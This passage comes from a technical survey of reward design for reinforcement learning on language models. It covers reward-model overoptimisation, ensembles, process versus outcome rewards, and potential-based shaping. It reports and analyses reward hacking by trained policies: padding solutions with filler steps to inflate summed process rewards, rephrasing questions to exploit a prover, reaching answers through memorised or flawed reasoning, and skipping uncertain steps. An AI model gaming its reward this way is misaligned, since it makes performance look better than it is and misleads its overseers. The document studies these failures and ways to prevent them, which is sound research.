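In practice, K should grow in line with log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the ceiling stops rising at a divergence of about 13. This value should not be used for PPO, because much of PPO's divergence comes from changes that do not affect the reward. The law also describes only the height of the peak, not the rate of decline after it.

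They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the peak gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

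This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root in √(log M). Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variance, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M). Each fit used only ten values of M, and the two functions are hard to tell apart over this range.

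The experiment also increased M only by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. It therefore shows the value of covering more prompts, and more comparisons on the same prompts might be worth less. It used no human preferences and trained no policy. To check KL-regularised training, it only reweighted the sampled responses towards the theoretical optimum.

### Ensembles of reward models

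If one reward model overrates an output, others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five copies of a 44-million-parameter reward model on the same data with different random seeds (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose two reward models score a degenerate output 3 and 0. Their scores could be combined by taking the mean (1.5), taking the lowest score (0), or subtracting half the variance from the mean (0.375). *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one expression, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where E averages over the plausible rewards r and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The expression approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small.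 Keeping only the first correction to the mean gives the variance rule.

In the 2023 experiments, the ensembles raised the final gold score of best-of-n by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but using the two cautious rules did not. Under PPO, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty weight of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

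An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If both reward models in the example score the degenerate output 3, all three rules give 3. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this through the variance of the average error of J reward models:

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Here σ² is the error variance of each model and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Adding models shrinks the first term, but the total never falls below ρσ². In their tests, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If the models have equal error variances, that implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

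In their best-of-32 test on grade-school mathematics problems, averaging five reward models worked modestly better than using single models. It raised the share of correct selected answers by 2.8 percentage points and reduced the overstatement of quality by 0.107 on a standardised scale. The average still selected a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had one among the 32 candidates. No other way of combining the scores reliably beat the plain mean, so the advantage of the cautious rules in 2023 did not reappear. The generator solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so this is limited evidence about stronger models.

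### Retraining between rounds

Another remedy is to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this by reweighting old labels. Some other methods update process reward models during training. The more direct approach is to collect new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again.

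Gao and colleagues predicted what this might achieve. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. Each extra round adds less than the one before, because the benefit grows with the logarithm of k.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds, each of which added preferences on 1,000 instructions. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and, in most runs, 70-million-parameter reward models. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high divergence. Most of the improvement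 came in the first three rounds.

Training the reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best. Training it on only the newest data also prevented the collapse, even though it then saw no more examples than in the first round, so fresh examples helped independently of the amount of data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds added little at 70 million parameters, but at 160 million it worked almost as well as pooling the data.

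Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This fits poorly with the 2022 prediction, which is based on the assumption that each round builds on the distance already covered. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design they tried.

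## Which failures can rewards for each step remove?

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a right answer based on invalid reasoning receives the full reward, and every step of a solution gets the same credit. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) lists two corresponding benefits of step feedback, which identifies the bad step and lets training correct mistakes in the middle of a solution that still ends in the right answer. Step rewards may also speed up learning on hard problems, where nearly every attempt fails.

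### What each reward teaches

Maya's four solutions show the difference. Suppose each step earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Four of the eight steps are correct, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If a step's advantage depends only on its own normalised reward, the two kinds of reward give these advantages:

| Solution | Outcome reward | Step labels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 |
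| 4 + 3 = 7, then 20 − 7 = 13 | −1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| 4 × 3 = 14, then 20 − 14 = 8 | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 9 | −1, −1 | +1, −1 |

In the solution with the cancelling errors, the outcome reward makes both errors more likely, while the step labels make them less likely. In the solution that ends in 9, a slip after a correct multiplication causes the outcome reward to lower the probability of both steps. The step labels lower only the probability of the slip.

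The credit each step gets depends on how steps are labelled and how their scores are combined. The line "20 − 7 = 13" gets +1 here because its arithmetic is correct, even though it follows a mistake. Some labelling schemes instead mark every step after the first mistake as incorrect. The DeepSeekMath method sums the normalised scores from each step onward, so it would give the correct multiplication in the last solution an advantage of 0, the same as the mistaken addition in the second solution.

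These figures describe a single batch. Over many batches, an outcome reward would correct much of the misplaced credit, because solutions that begin "4 × 3 = 12" usually end in 8, while those that begin "4 × 3 = 14" usually end in 6. For occasional slips, step labels therefore mainly reduce noise. They matter more when a flaw reliably leaves the answer right, because an outcome reward won't discourage that flaw however many samples are used. This happens, for example, when the policy has memorised the answer or can guess it from a short list of options.

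### Learning when every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from the reward when all the solutions in a group score the same. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G solutions is all right or all wrong with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At p = 0.01, the chance that every sample fails is about 92% for groups of 8 and 53% for groups of 64. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this happens in practice. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, no sampled solution earned a reward on 45.6% of MATH problems and on 82.9% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. One pass of GRPO through the data lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. When every sample fails and training includes a KL penalty, the only force on the policy is the penalty's pull back towards the starting model.

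Step rewards can rank solutions that reach a wrong answer. The solution that ends "20 − 12 = 9" has one correct step before its first mistake, while the one that begins "4 + 3 = 7" has none. Both get a reward of 0 for the final answer, but with step rewards, training can favour the first.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this by using a process reward model only for groups in which every solution failed. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.1% to 72.1% on grade-school problems, from 39.8% to 41.6% on a MATH test set, and from 15.1% to 27.7% on problems from the AMC school competition. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less than 4 percentage points on each of six benchmarks. The share of problems with no reward fell faster than under plain GRPO, as expected from the argument, but the accuracy gains were modest except for the smaller model's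 gain on the AMC.

### The first comparisons, 2022 and 2023

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tracked two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of right answers whose solution contains at least one incorrect step. The researchers estimated reasoning error by having human raters check solutions to 200 problems for each model.

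One version of the model learned only from final answers, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. The researchers sampled 96 solutions to each problem from it, fine-tuned it on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle, a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration. Another version imitated worked solutions that people had written. Other versions used expert iteration against a learned reward model, trained on either final answers (an outcome reward model, or ORM) or human step labels (a PRM). At test time, each version sampled 96 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

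| Training | Choice among samples | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM as reward | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM as reward | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM as reward | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Imitation and final-answer training led to almost the same final-answer error when answers were chosen by majority voting, but the model trained on final answers reached right answers through flawed reasoning much more often. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. For the model trained on final answers, the reasoning error is 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough.

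The experiment gives less support to step labels themselves. Reinforcement learning against an ORM removed most of the excess reasoning error, and after imitation the ORM and the PRM did about equally well. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They suggest that a network can learn to recognise correct steps more easily than to compute the answer. They also warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps more often lead to good outcomes. They trained their PRM on only 1,560 labelled solutions, starting from the ORM's weights, so the two models were not very different to begin with.

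Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported a clear advantage for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They tested only selection among solutions written by one fixed model, and did no reinforcement learning on that model. Their PRM, fine-tuned from GPT-4 on the 800,000 human labels of PRM800K, estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. When they chose the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem, they got 78.2% of 500 MATH problems right. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams newer than the model's training data, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

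The PRM and the ORM were trained on different solutions, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison, training reward models on identical solutions and using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels again worked better than labels for whole solutions. They favour credit assignment as the explanation. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so the label "wrong" adds little information, whereas a label on the first bad step shows where the error is and that the steps before it were correct.

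The model that wrote the solutions never changed, so it could not learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. The 2023 result is good evidence that a PRM can choose good solutions, but it doesn't show whether a PRM makes a good training target. Liu and colleagues find that later results on that question are mixed.

### Flawed reasoning in more recent models

Stronger models still reach right answers through flawed reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning behind right answers from three language models, and it found flaws in 20–40% of them. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%, so the number of such answers must have grown. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) similarly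 reports that on hard problems, the reasoning behind right answers was poor at the start and stayed poor during training.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning into six types. Some check a few cases and assume a general rule, and some contain an error that happens not to affect the answer. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears after a derivation that does not lead to it. To find the source of these results, the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They suspect that the model had memorised the answers, though they note that this evidence is only a correlation. An outcome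 reward cannot discourage the use of memorised answers that are reliably correct.

They also gave 32 questions to several leading models of 2025. GPT-5 reached the right answer on 29, with flawed reasoning in 4 cases, and o4-mini on 25, with flawed reasoning in 12. The researchers had picked questions on which their own small model reached right answers only through flawed reasoning, so these rates do not estimate how often the leading models' reasoning is flawed in general.

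Checking the reasoning during training does lower the rate. Ding and colleagues trained a grader to find the first error in a solution, and then paid 1 for a sound right answer, 0 for a flawed right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a share α of the solutions is sound and a share β is wrong, the average reward is α − β. A flawed right answer therefore has a positive advantage while wrong solutions outnumber sound ones, and a negative advantage afterwards. Ding and colleagues wanted this switch because flawed solutions had sped up learning in the early stages. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the results were:

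| Benchmark | Flawed share, final-answer reward | Flawed share, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Accuracy also rose, for instance from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024. A language model made these judgements, but a small human check also found an improvement, with flaws in 15 of 60 right answers before the penalty and 9 of 60 after it. The penalty helped least on multiple-choice questions, where a guess can easily be right.

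Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution, which a trained grader assigned using a rubric for each problem. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 cases to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed derivations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the grader's training scores and judged the results, so its systematic errors could affect all three. Human checks found no sign that its judgements were biased towards the rubric-trained model.

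Both methods give one reward for the whole solution, so they show that checking the reasoning helps, but not that rewarding each step does. When Ding and colleagues instead rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the policy learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the uncertain ones. Its early gains then stalled.

Step labels also fail to detect when valid reasoning plays no part in producing the answer, so a reward for correct steps alone would give that reasoning full credit. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's probability of giving the same answer changes when its reasoning is cut off at successive points. A small change means that the answer was mostly determined before the model wrote the reasoning. During training on final answers,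 the answer's measured dependence on the reasoning fell on 19 of 40 tasks. Adding a reward for dependence, and another for reasoning from which a second model could recover the answer, improved both properties without reducing accuracy.

### The labels must stay accurate

The cleanest evidence for step supervision comes from problems on which a program can check every step. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated word problems from graphs that specify each quantity and what it depends on, then trained 100-million-parameter models on them from scratch. Adding the share of correct steps to the outcome reward raised first-attempt success by 4–5% on problems longer than any in training. An attempt succeeded only if both the answer and all the reasoning were correct. Some improvement is unsurprising because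 the same check served as reward and as test, but since its labels are exact, a higher score does mean better reasoning.

Outside such settings, the labels usually come from a learned grader. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a PRM makes gaming possible again, at the level of steps, after checked final answers had removed it. Agrawal and colleagues found that a PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on a MATH test set, but that it gave low scores to many correct solutions on DAPO-MATH. This weakens the argument about learning speed, because graders are most needed on problems where every attempt fails, and those are mostly hard.

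The labels also have to remain accurate for the solutions that the policy writes later in training. Mang and colleagues kept their grader fixed during training, and they acknowledge that such a grader may score new kinds of valid reasoning too low as the policy improves.

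## When does a step reward leave the best policy unchanged?

One way of rewarding steps leaves the best policy unchanged however inaccurate the step scores are. It comes from classical reinforcement learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which rewards for partial progress prevent this.

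### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding a bonus to the ordinary reward to guide learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates the 1999 theorem: the set of best policies stays the same if the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For a language model, s is the partial solution before a step and s′ is the partial solution after it. The potential Φ can be any function of the partial solution, including a PRM's score. The discount factor γ is nearly always 1 in language-model training, so the reward for each step is the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

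With γ = 1 the proof is a single sum. Let s₀ be the problem and s_T the finished solution. The bonuses add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Φ(s₀) depends only on the problem. If Φ also has the same value c for every finished solution, the bonuses add c − Φ(s₀) to the total reward of every solution to that problem. The gaps between solutions stay the same, and so does the ranking of all policies. A KL penalty does not upset this, because a constant added to every reward cancels out of the formula for π*.

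The condition on finished solutions is essential because without it the bonuses add Φ(s_T), which depends on what the policy wrote. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step's bonus includes some potential that the next step's bonus subtracts, but no step follows the last one. The standard remedy is to set the final potential to zero, though any other constant would also work. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits this remedy to Grześ.

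Here are two four-step solutions to Maya's problem. The right one reads "Maya buys 4 pens at 3 dollars", "4 × 3 = 12", "She pays 20", "20 − 12 = 8". The wrong one reads "Maya has 20 dollars for 4 pens", "20 ÷ 4 = 5 per pen", "5 − 3 = 2", "The change is 2". Its last step is wrong because 2 dollars are left over on each of the four pens. Suppose a flawed PRM scores the wrong solution higher than the right one at every step. The bonuses below use the PRM's score as the potential, except that the potential after step 4 is 0.

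| | Problem | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution, PRM score | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Right solution, bonus | | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Wrong solution, PRM score | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Wrong solution, bonus | | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.95 |

The bonuses add up to −0.50 in both cases. With an outcome reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the totals are 0.50 and −0.50, which are still 1 apart. Multiplying every bonus by 100 would not change that gap.

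If the final potential were the PRM's final score instead of 0, the bonuses would add up to +0.10 for the right solution and +0.48 for the wrong one. With the bonuses weighted three times as heavily, the right solution would total 1.30 and the wrong one 1.44.

### What the bonus can change

If the final potential is 0, the return from any step onward is R − Φ(s), where R is the outcome reward and s is the partial solution before that step. Φ(s) does not depend on which step the policy writes next, so it acts as a baseline and can make updates less noisy if it predicts the outcome well. Ng and colleagues suggested using the best achievable future reward from each state as the potential, when it is known, and found that this sped up learning in a simple navigation task.

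The bonus also works like a better starting estimate of value. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that learn a table of Q-values, estimates of the future reward for taking action a in state s. One agent receives the bonuses. The other receives none, but its table starts out higher by Φ(s). With γ = 1, the first agent's correction after each action is proportional to

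r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Grouping each Φ with the Q-value for the same state turns this into the second agent's correction. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), so both agents behave identically if their choices depend only on differences between Q-values. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the same holds for neural networks. The nearest counterpart for a language model is to initialise the value function from a PRM, which researchers have tried in code generation.

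A bad potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that if starting values are too low, the time needed to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Training may therefore stop long before it reaches the best policy, even though the theorem guarantees that this policy is unchanged.

The guarantee also limits how much the bonus can help. In plain GRPO the bonuses have no effect, because they add the same constant to every total in the group and subtracting the group's mean removes it. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when only success earns a reward, zero final potentials give all failed attempts the same return. Its method keeps non-zero final potentials, giving up the guarantee to learn faster. A step reward that ranks failed solutions, as in the experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, therefore can't be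 pure potential-based shaping.

### Why ordinary process rewards lack the guarantee

The shaping theorem does not cover the usual way of using PRMs, which is to reward each step with its own score. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a step's reward to log q, where q is the PRM's probability that the step is correct. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, nonetheless cites the theorem as the reason PRMs are a principled source of reward.

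Using the raw scores in the table above as step rewards would give the right solution a total of 1 + 2.40 = 3.40 and the wrong one 0 + 3.63 = 3.63, so the best policy would then write the wrong solution.

Any step reward in text generation can be written as a difference of potentials. A partial solution contains all its earlier steps, so Φ can be the running total of their scores. The final potential is then the total score, which differs from one solution to another. The guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged therefore depends entirely on the condition on finished solutions.

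A correctly built bonus can lose the guarantee if training then shifts it. DeepSeek's step version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean step reward from every step's reward. The eight bonuses in the table have a mean of −0.125, so subtracting it would add 0.125 to each step, and a solution's total would depend on how many steps it has.

### Three things a step score can estimate

Besides a step's correctness or the chance of success after it, a step score can estimate how much the step changed that chance. Suppose the policy has a 50% chance of solving Maya's problem before it writes anything:

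| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 3 = 12" | yes | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| then "Maya bought 4 pens" | yes | 0.90 | 0 |
| "4 + 3 = 7" | no | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| then "20 − 7 = 13" | yes | 0.02 | −0.08 |

The restatement in the second row adds nothing, yet it scores well on both correctness and chance of success. Only the change is zero.

The change in the chance of success is a difference of potentials, with that chance as Φ. For a finished solution, the chance is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the changes add up to the outcome reward minus the starting chance. This total is not constant, but it leaves the best policy unchanged because it only gives the outcome more weight. This would not hold if a learned model's estimate replaced the checked outcome at the end.

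### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call this change progress and use it as a step reward. They measure it with a second language model, the prover, which tries to complete the solution from before and after each step. The credit for step a after partial solution s is

Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

Here Q^π is the chance that the policy π succeeds after the step, A^μ is the change in the prover μ's chance of success, and α is a weight.

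The step reward measures progress under a separate prover policy, μ, because progress under the policy being trained, π, would add no information. Policy-gradient training already credits each step with how much it improves π's chance of success. If μ were the same as π, adding the step reward with weight α would make the average update 1 + α times the update from the outcome reward alone, which amounts to a larger learning rate.

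Measured progress is close to zero when the prover is very weak or very strong, because a very weak prover fails from almost any point in a solution and a very strong one succeeds. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with provers that sample K solutions and keep a correct one if there is any. If each sample succeeds with probability q, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. For a step that raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, measured progress is 0.20 at K = 1, 0.42 at K = 4 and only 0.03 at K = 32. In their analysis, a good prover can be weaker than the policy. Its chance of success differs clearly between the steps that the policy might write, and its ranking of those steps is not too different from the policy's.

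A toy experiment supports this. A small network had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden five-token pattern, and earned a reward only if the whole pattern appeared. With progress rewards from a prover of medium strength, the network reached 100% success in 350 updates. The outcome reward alone was ineffective, and much weaker or stronger provers did not help.

They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, using a learned model to predict the prover's progress. Compared with their fine-tuned starting points, accuracy rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. Both gains were more than 7% larger than with outcome rewards alone, and training matched the outcome-reward runs with about one-sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter starting model was the best prover for both policies, and a fixed predictor of its progress kept helping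 after the policies had outperformed the prover.

When the reward was a strong prover's chance of success itself, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so each rephrasing earned a high reward.

The shaping theorem does not explain the gains from progress rewards. If training also credited each step with all later progress, the return from that step would be (1 + α)R − αV^μ(s), where V^μ(s) is the prover's chance of success before the step. The last term is a baseline, so the average update would again only scale the outcome-reward update. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with its own progress alone. This gives useful steps credit in failed solutions, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The evidence for the method is therefore empirical, and the training results come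 from two models on one mathematics benchmark. Setlur and colleagues also acknowledge that errors in the learned predictor limit performance, and that they have no automatic way to choose a good prover as the policy changes.

*SHAPE* (2026) also rewards gains in potential, but to save tokens it uses a discount that depends on the length of each reasoning segment. With this discount, successive potentials no longer cancel exactly, so the invariance proof does not carry over directly.

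### Adjusting a process reward to restore the guarantee

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026), a short paper at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, adapts two general methods to PRMs. The simpler one, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the solution's average PRM score from the score of each step. The right solution in the table has scores of 0.60, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60, which average 0.60, so its steps earn 0, +0.10, −0.10 and 0. The adjusted scores always add up to zero, so the solution's total reward equals its outcome reward.

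Subtracting the mean step score protects the best policy when training maximises the total reward of whole solutions, but crediting each step with only the rewards from that step onward can undo this protection. Suppose a PRM scores steps +1 or −1, and three steps that each score +1 can lead to either of two final steps. One gives the right answer but scores −1, and the other gives a wrong answer but scores +1. With the right answer, the mean is 0.5, so the last step earns 1 + (−1 − 0.5) = −0.5. With the wrong answer, the mean is 1, so the last step earns 0 + (1 − 1) = 0. The last step therefore earns more for the wrong answer, even though the solution with the right answer has the higher total reward. An ordinary potential avoids this problem because it depends only on what the policy has already written, whereas the mean also depends on later steps.

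The other method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a PRM reward only where it would alter which solutions are best. It raises the rewards of correct solutions that score below the best correct one, and lowers those of wrong solutions just enough to keep their totals below that of the best correct one. Wrong solutions can therefore have different totals, which potential-based shaping with a zero final potential doesn't allow. This is possible because, although only the potential form is safe in every environment, other forms can be safe when more is known about a particular one. In text generation, each step only adds to the text, and ADOPS can use the outcomes of completed solutions.

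To test both methods, Forbes and colleagues re-scored about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions from VersaPRM, a dataset that labels each reasoning step +1 or −1. For each question, they looked for the solution with the highest total of step labels and outcome reward:

| Reward | Right, highest total | Right, lower total | Wrong, highest total | Wrong, lower total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
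| Original | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

The 44.8% overstates the danger because it includes right solutions that were outscored only by other right solutions. The 3.2% of solutions that were wrong but had the highest total are more worrying. Solutions with the highest total made up 10.6% of the data, so about three in ten of them were wrong. Under Delta, an earlier rule that resembles shaping, 13.5% of all solutions were both wrong and tied for the highest total.

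This shows that summed step labels can favour wrong answers in real data. The zeros for GRM and ADOPS are weaker evidence, because they follow from how the methods calculate the totals. The paper reports no training run, so it does not show whether a language model learns better with the adjusted rewards.

Experiments outside language modelling suggest that preserving the best policy can make learning harder. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the original versions of these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. Agents trained with GRM did no better than an agent given an ordinary exploration bonus, which does not guarantee that the best policy is preserved. Agents trained with ADOPS did better than that agent.

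## Why does adding up step scores reward padding?

A process reward model usually outputs a probability, so even a step it rates poorly scores above zero. If training adds these scores up, every extra step raises the total, so the policy can get more reward by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen on mathematics problems and tested two rules to prevent it.

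### Training with raw step scores

They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. In every run, the model received a correctness reward based on a rule that compared its final answer with the known one. Some runs added the score of an outcome reward model or a PRM. They trained the PRM on hard labels that they made with the sampling method from *Math-Shepherd*.

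The starting model solved 24.90% of the MATH test problems when it always chose the most probable next token. Training on the correctness reward alone raised this to 30.58%. Adding the outcome reward model made no difference (30.57%), probably because it only estimates what the correctness reward already checks. Adding the PRM's raw scores cut accuracy to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions.

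In one example, the task was to find the tenth term of a sequence. The policy wrote short headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" but did none of the work, and the PRM scored these steps between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were fragments such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. The solution's total reward was 146.42. The correctness reward was worth at most 5 and each step at most 1, so the solution must have had at least 142 steps. As solutions grew longer, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji.

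The PRM overrated the headings. It rated the fragments low, but they still increased the total reward because 0.12 is positive. A better PRM would therefore have solved the problem only if it scored filler at almost exactly zero.

The labelling method may explain why the headings scored so well. A step gets a label of 1 if another model can still finish the problem from there, and adding a heading to a sound partial solution does not prevent that. The restatement "Maya bought 4 pens" scored well earlier for the same reason, although it did not change the chance of success.

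### How filler can outscore a right answer

Gao, Xu and colleagues gave the correctness reward a weight of 5 and the PRM's scores a weight of 1. With these weights, a correct solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 would get 3.5 for its steps and 5 for its answer, a total of 8.5. A wrong solution with the same four scores, followed by ten filler steps that score 0.9 each, would get nothing for its answer but still total 3.5 + 9 = 12.5.

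Six filler steps would have been enough to outscore the right solution, or 39 if each scored only 0.13. A padded wrong solution outscores the right one once the number of filler steps exceeds w/f, where w is the weight on correctness and f is the score of a filler step. Raising w to 100 would raise the number needed to 112 steps at 0.9 each, so a heavier weight protects the right answer only if solutions cannot get that long. It also wouldn't stop the policy from padding right solutions, which would earn an extra 9 points from the same ten steps.

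Summing also distorts the credit that earlier steps get. PPO credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, so the first step has a return of 12.5 in the padded solution and 8.5 in the right one. If the padded solution's mistake is in its second step, that step has a return of 11.6, and training can make the mistake more likely because of the filler after it.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, make the same point about the range of possible returns, which grows with the number of steps. In their experiments with a different PRM and larger Qwen models, training on summed scores collapsed at step 25. They replaced the sum with the lowest step score, which also has failures.

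### Averaging and length penalties

Dividing the sum by the number of steps reduces the reward for padding but doesn't remove it. The right solution then averages 0.875 and the padded one 12.5/14, or 0.893, so the padded one still has the higher step score. The difference is now too small to outweigh a right answer, since the totals with the correctness reward are 5.875 and 0.893. But between two solutions that are both right or both wrong, padding still raises the score whenever the filler scores above the average of the other steps.

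Averaging step scores also rewards padding, because extra high-scoring steps reduce the effect of a mistake. A solution with three steps scored 0.9 and one wrong step scored 0.1 averages 0.70. Adding ten filler steps scored 0.9 raises the average to 0.84 without fixing the error.

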